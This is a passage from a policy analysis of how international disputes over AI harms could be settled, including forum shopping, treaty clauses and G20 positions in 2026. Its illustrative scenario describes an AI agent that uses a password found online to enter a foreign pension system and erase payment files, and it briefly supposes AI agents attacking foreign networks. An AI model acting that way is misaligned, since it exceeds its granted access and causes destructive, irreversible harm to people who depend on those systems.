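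These are good reasons to have several bodies for research, standards and aid, but they are weaker for disputes, which need to end. Klein and Patrick acknowledge that a regime complex can leave gaps, produce inconsistent policies and let dissatisfied governments turn to other institutions. The four functions they assign to it do not include settling disputes. If two of its institutions disagreed about the same AI system, neither would have authority over the other.

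### Forum shopping and conflicting rulings

Forum shopping means choosing the forum most likely to give the result one wants. It is not always abusive. For example, campaigners against landmines abandoned a deadlocked UN negotiation and obtained a treaty elsewhere in 1997. But Cihon and colleagues point out that it usually favours powerful states. In the dispute over intellectual property in trade, rich countries moved the issue from the UN's trade and development agency to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries.

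The swordfish dispute between Chile and the EU shows how one disagreement can become two cases. From 1991, Chile refused to let Spanish ships land swordfish caught on the high seas nearby, saying that they were overfishing the stock. In 2000 the EU complained to the WTO that Chile was obstructing trade. Chile went to the law of the sea tribunal and argued that the EU had failed in its duty to conserve the fish.

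Each side had chosen the forum whose rules favoured it. The WTO panellists would have focused mainly on access to ports, and the law of the sea judges on conservation. If both had ruled, the WTO panel could have told Chile to open its ports to fish that the judges had found the EU should not have caught. The two sides suspended both cases in 2001 under a temporary deal, reached a longer-term one in 2008 and formally ended the cases in 2009 and 2010. The threat of contradictory rulings may have encouraged them to settle, but nobody decided which rules took priority.

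An AI dispute could be split between two forums in the same way. If India banned an American medical chatbot after several deaths, the United States could challenge the ban at the WTO, while India could argue in another forum that the United States had failed to supervise the developer. The WTO panel might find that a warning label would have been enough, while the other forum might find that the developer should never have released the chatbot.

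Sometimes a treaty requires its members to take their disputes to one forum. In 2001 Ireland began an arbitration against the United Kingdom under the law of the sea convention over the MOX plant, a nuclear fuel factory at Sellafield. The European Commission objected, and in 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken EU law by asking outside arbitrators to decide a dispute about matters that law covered. Ireland withdrew its claim in 2007, and the arbitrators never ruled on the plant's safety. For the same reason, France probably could not take Ireland to a new AI tribunal over a failure to enforce the EU's AI Act.

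International courts have disagreed about when a state is responsible for the acts of a group it supports, which would matter for AI. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a state's overall control of an organised armed group could be enough. The International Court of Justice rejected that view in 2007 and kept its stricter test, which requires effective control of each operation. If a government financed and coordinated a private team whose AI agents attacked foreign networks, but let the team pick its targets, the outcome could depend on which test the judges used.

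A treaty can limit these problems without creating a central court. It can state which forum hears a dispute first, make a party choose one forum and keep to it, or require later panels to accept the facts that an earlier one established. These clauses would bind only the states that joined the treaty.

### An AI agent that stops pension payments

Suppose a company in country B runs an AI agent that deletes old data for business customers. The agent finds a password online, enters country A's pension system and erases the payment files. Two million people go unpaid for nine days. B's government played no part, but it had received two earlier reports about the agent and done nothing.

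Part of this may be close to reality. In November 2026 someone attacked the computer systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, thought the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although the investigation was still under way.

Country A would have the following options:

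| Forum | Who can file | Is consent likely? | Time to a decision | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own courts | A's government or the pensioners, against the company | Not needed | Days for an urgent order, often years for damages | An order to stop and compensation |
| B's courts | The same | Not needed | Similar | The same, but easier to enforce in B |
| OECD contact point in B, if it has one | Pensioners, unions or campaign groups, against the company | Uncertain, since the company can decline | About a year | Agreed changes or a critical statement |
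| International Organization for Mediation | A with B, or possibly with the company | Possible if both want to avoid publicity | Weeks or months | Terms that both accept |
| Arbitration at the PCA | A, against B or the company | Unlikely unless a treaty or contract already provides for it | Six months to ten years | A binding award, usually of money |
| ICJ | A, against B | Unlikely unless both accepted its jurisdiction beforehand | Weeks for interim orders, years for a judgment | A finding of breach, an order to stop, compensation |
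| UN Security Council | Any state, if the dispute could endanger peace | Not needed, but a permanent member can veto action | Days, or never | Recommendations or, in extreme cases, sanctions |
| WTO | B, against A, if A bans the company's products | Already given by both if they are members | Two to five years in past disputes over bans | A ruling against A's ban |
| Investor-state arbitration | The company, against A, if A destroys its business there | Already given by A if a treaty covers the company | Usually several years | Compensation from A |

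The wide range in how long arbitration takes comes from actual cases. The Centre for International Law reports that Rwanda began an arbitration against the United Kingdom over their asylum agreement in November 2025, and that the arbitrators were due to decide in May 2026. Ukraine waited from 2016 until April 2026 for an award in its case against Russia over rights in the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov. That dispute concerned a whole coastline rather than one agreement, and Russia contested the arbitrators' jurisdiction.

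A should begin with negotiation and its own courts. It can ask B on the first day to stop the agent and preserve its logs, and a judge in A can freeze any property the company has there. If the company has none, A will need B's courts to enforce the judgment. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention helps in some countries, but its rule for accidents covers only death, injury and damage to physical property, so erased payment files may not qualify. The rule also requires the act that caused the harm to have taken place in the country where the court sits, and the company would argue that it ran the agent in B. So A might do better to sue in B from the start, even though it would lose the advantage of its own judges.

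Country A could separately argue at the ICJ that Country B breached its duty of due diligence by failing to investigate after the two reports. The two million unpaid pensioners would help show that the harm was serious. If B has not accepted the court's jurisdiction, A can propose mediation or arbitration, but B has little reason to agree unless A can offer or withhold something B wants.

A could also face new cases if it banned everything the company sells. B could challenge the ban at the WTO, and the company might claim compensation as an investor. A would then argue before one set of adjudicators that the agent was too dangerous to allow, while the company argued before another that A's poor password security had caused the whole incident. The adjudicators might reach different conclusions from the same logs.

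A new tribunal could hear A's claims against B and the company together, but only if B had joined and the treaty covered private companies. An expert list would not give A any new right to sue, but it could let A, B and the company appoint the same investigator and use the report in every case. A specialised agency would be the most useful design in the first week, if its members were required to hand over logs quickly and suspend a dangerous agent. Under the present arrangement, A would probably recover some money in a national court but might never obtain a ruling on B's conduct.

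### Government positions in late 2026

None of the main government proposals on AI includes a procedure for settling disputes, and the United States opposes new oversight institutions altogether.

The United States holds the 2026 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said, before a September ministerial meeting in North Carolina, that the United States would urge members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

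G20 ministers reached a consensus on 2 September. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists its six subjects: policies that favour innovation, the use of technology for prosperity, technical training, intellectual property in AI, standards, and investment in industry and supply chains. The ministers also adopted the Carolina Principles for new technologies. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), governments should use existing rules for each sector where they are suitable, and regulate further only for new problems.

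Washington's position would rule out a new AI agency and probably a new tribunal. It conflicts less clearly with an expert list at the PCA, which would not oversee anyone. Stan notes that the G20 cannot compel its members, but that governments cite its agreed wording when they make domestic policy. If the G20 agreed on wording against new institutions, any government that wanted to avoid joining one could cite it.

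China backs its own AI organisation, WAICO, which has no known dispute procedure, and wants the UN to have a leading role. At the G20 innovation ministers' meeting in North Carolina, its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, called for multilateral AI governance with broad consensus and said the UN should be the main channel for setting standards (Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026)). This is not an endorsement of a UN court on AI. The World Internet Conference report's proposal for binding arbitration comes from experts, and China's government has generally preferred negotiation and mediation to courts in disputes with other states.

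**United Kingdom.** Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that Burnham hoped to use it to broker a worldwide agreement, with Britain as an "honest broker" between the United States, China and the EU. On 30 November Burnham named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office describes four aims:

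- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The UK AI Security Institute has told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain will seek an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces its own dedicated AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

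The announcement does not mention disputes, but prompt incident reports and independent checks would provide much of the evidence that country A needs in the pension example. Britain has offered to help negotiate the compact as an honest broker, not to mediate between states that later accuse each other of breaking it.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance ended its first meeting, in July 2026, with a summary that does not bind governments. The General Assembly's list of subjects for the Dialogue includes safe AI, help for poorer countries, human rights, open-source software and compatibility between national rules, but not dispute settlement. After the next meeting, in 2027, governments are supposed to agree on common priorities for a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement from 2024. A state that wanted a dispute procedure could propose it there.

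G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). Ten days before the summit, Russia's foreign ministry said governments still disagreed about parts of the draft declaration (RIA Novosti, *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД*, 2026). Britain has promised to publish details of new international AI standards before the leaders meet.

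The Manchester Compact could still include a modest dispute clause. Governments could promise to answer another member's questions about an AI incident within a few days, preserve the logs, and accept a mediator if the answers did not settle the matter. This would require no new institution, so the United States would have less reason to oppose it. But a government could give evasive answers, as Russia did over the Navalny poisoning, unless an independent expert could check them against the logs.
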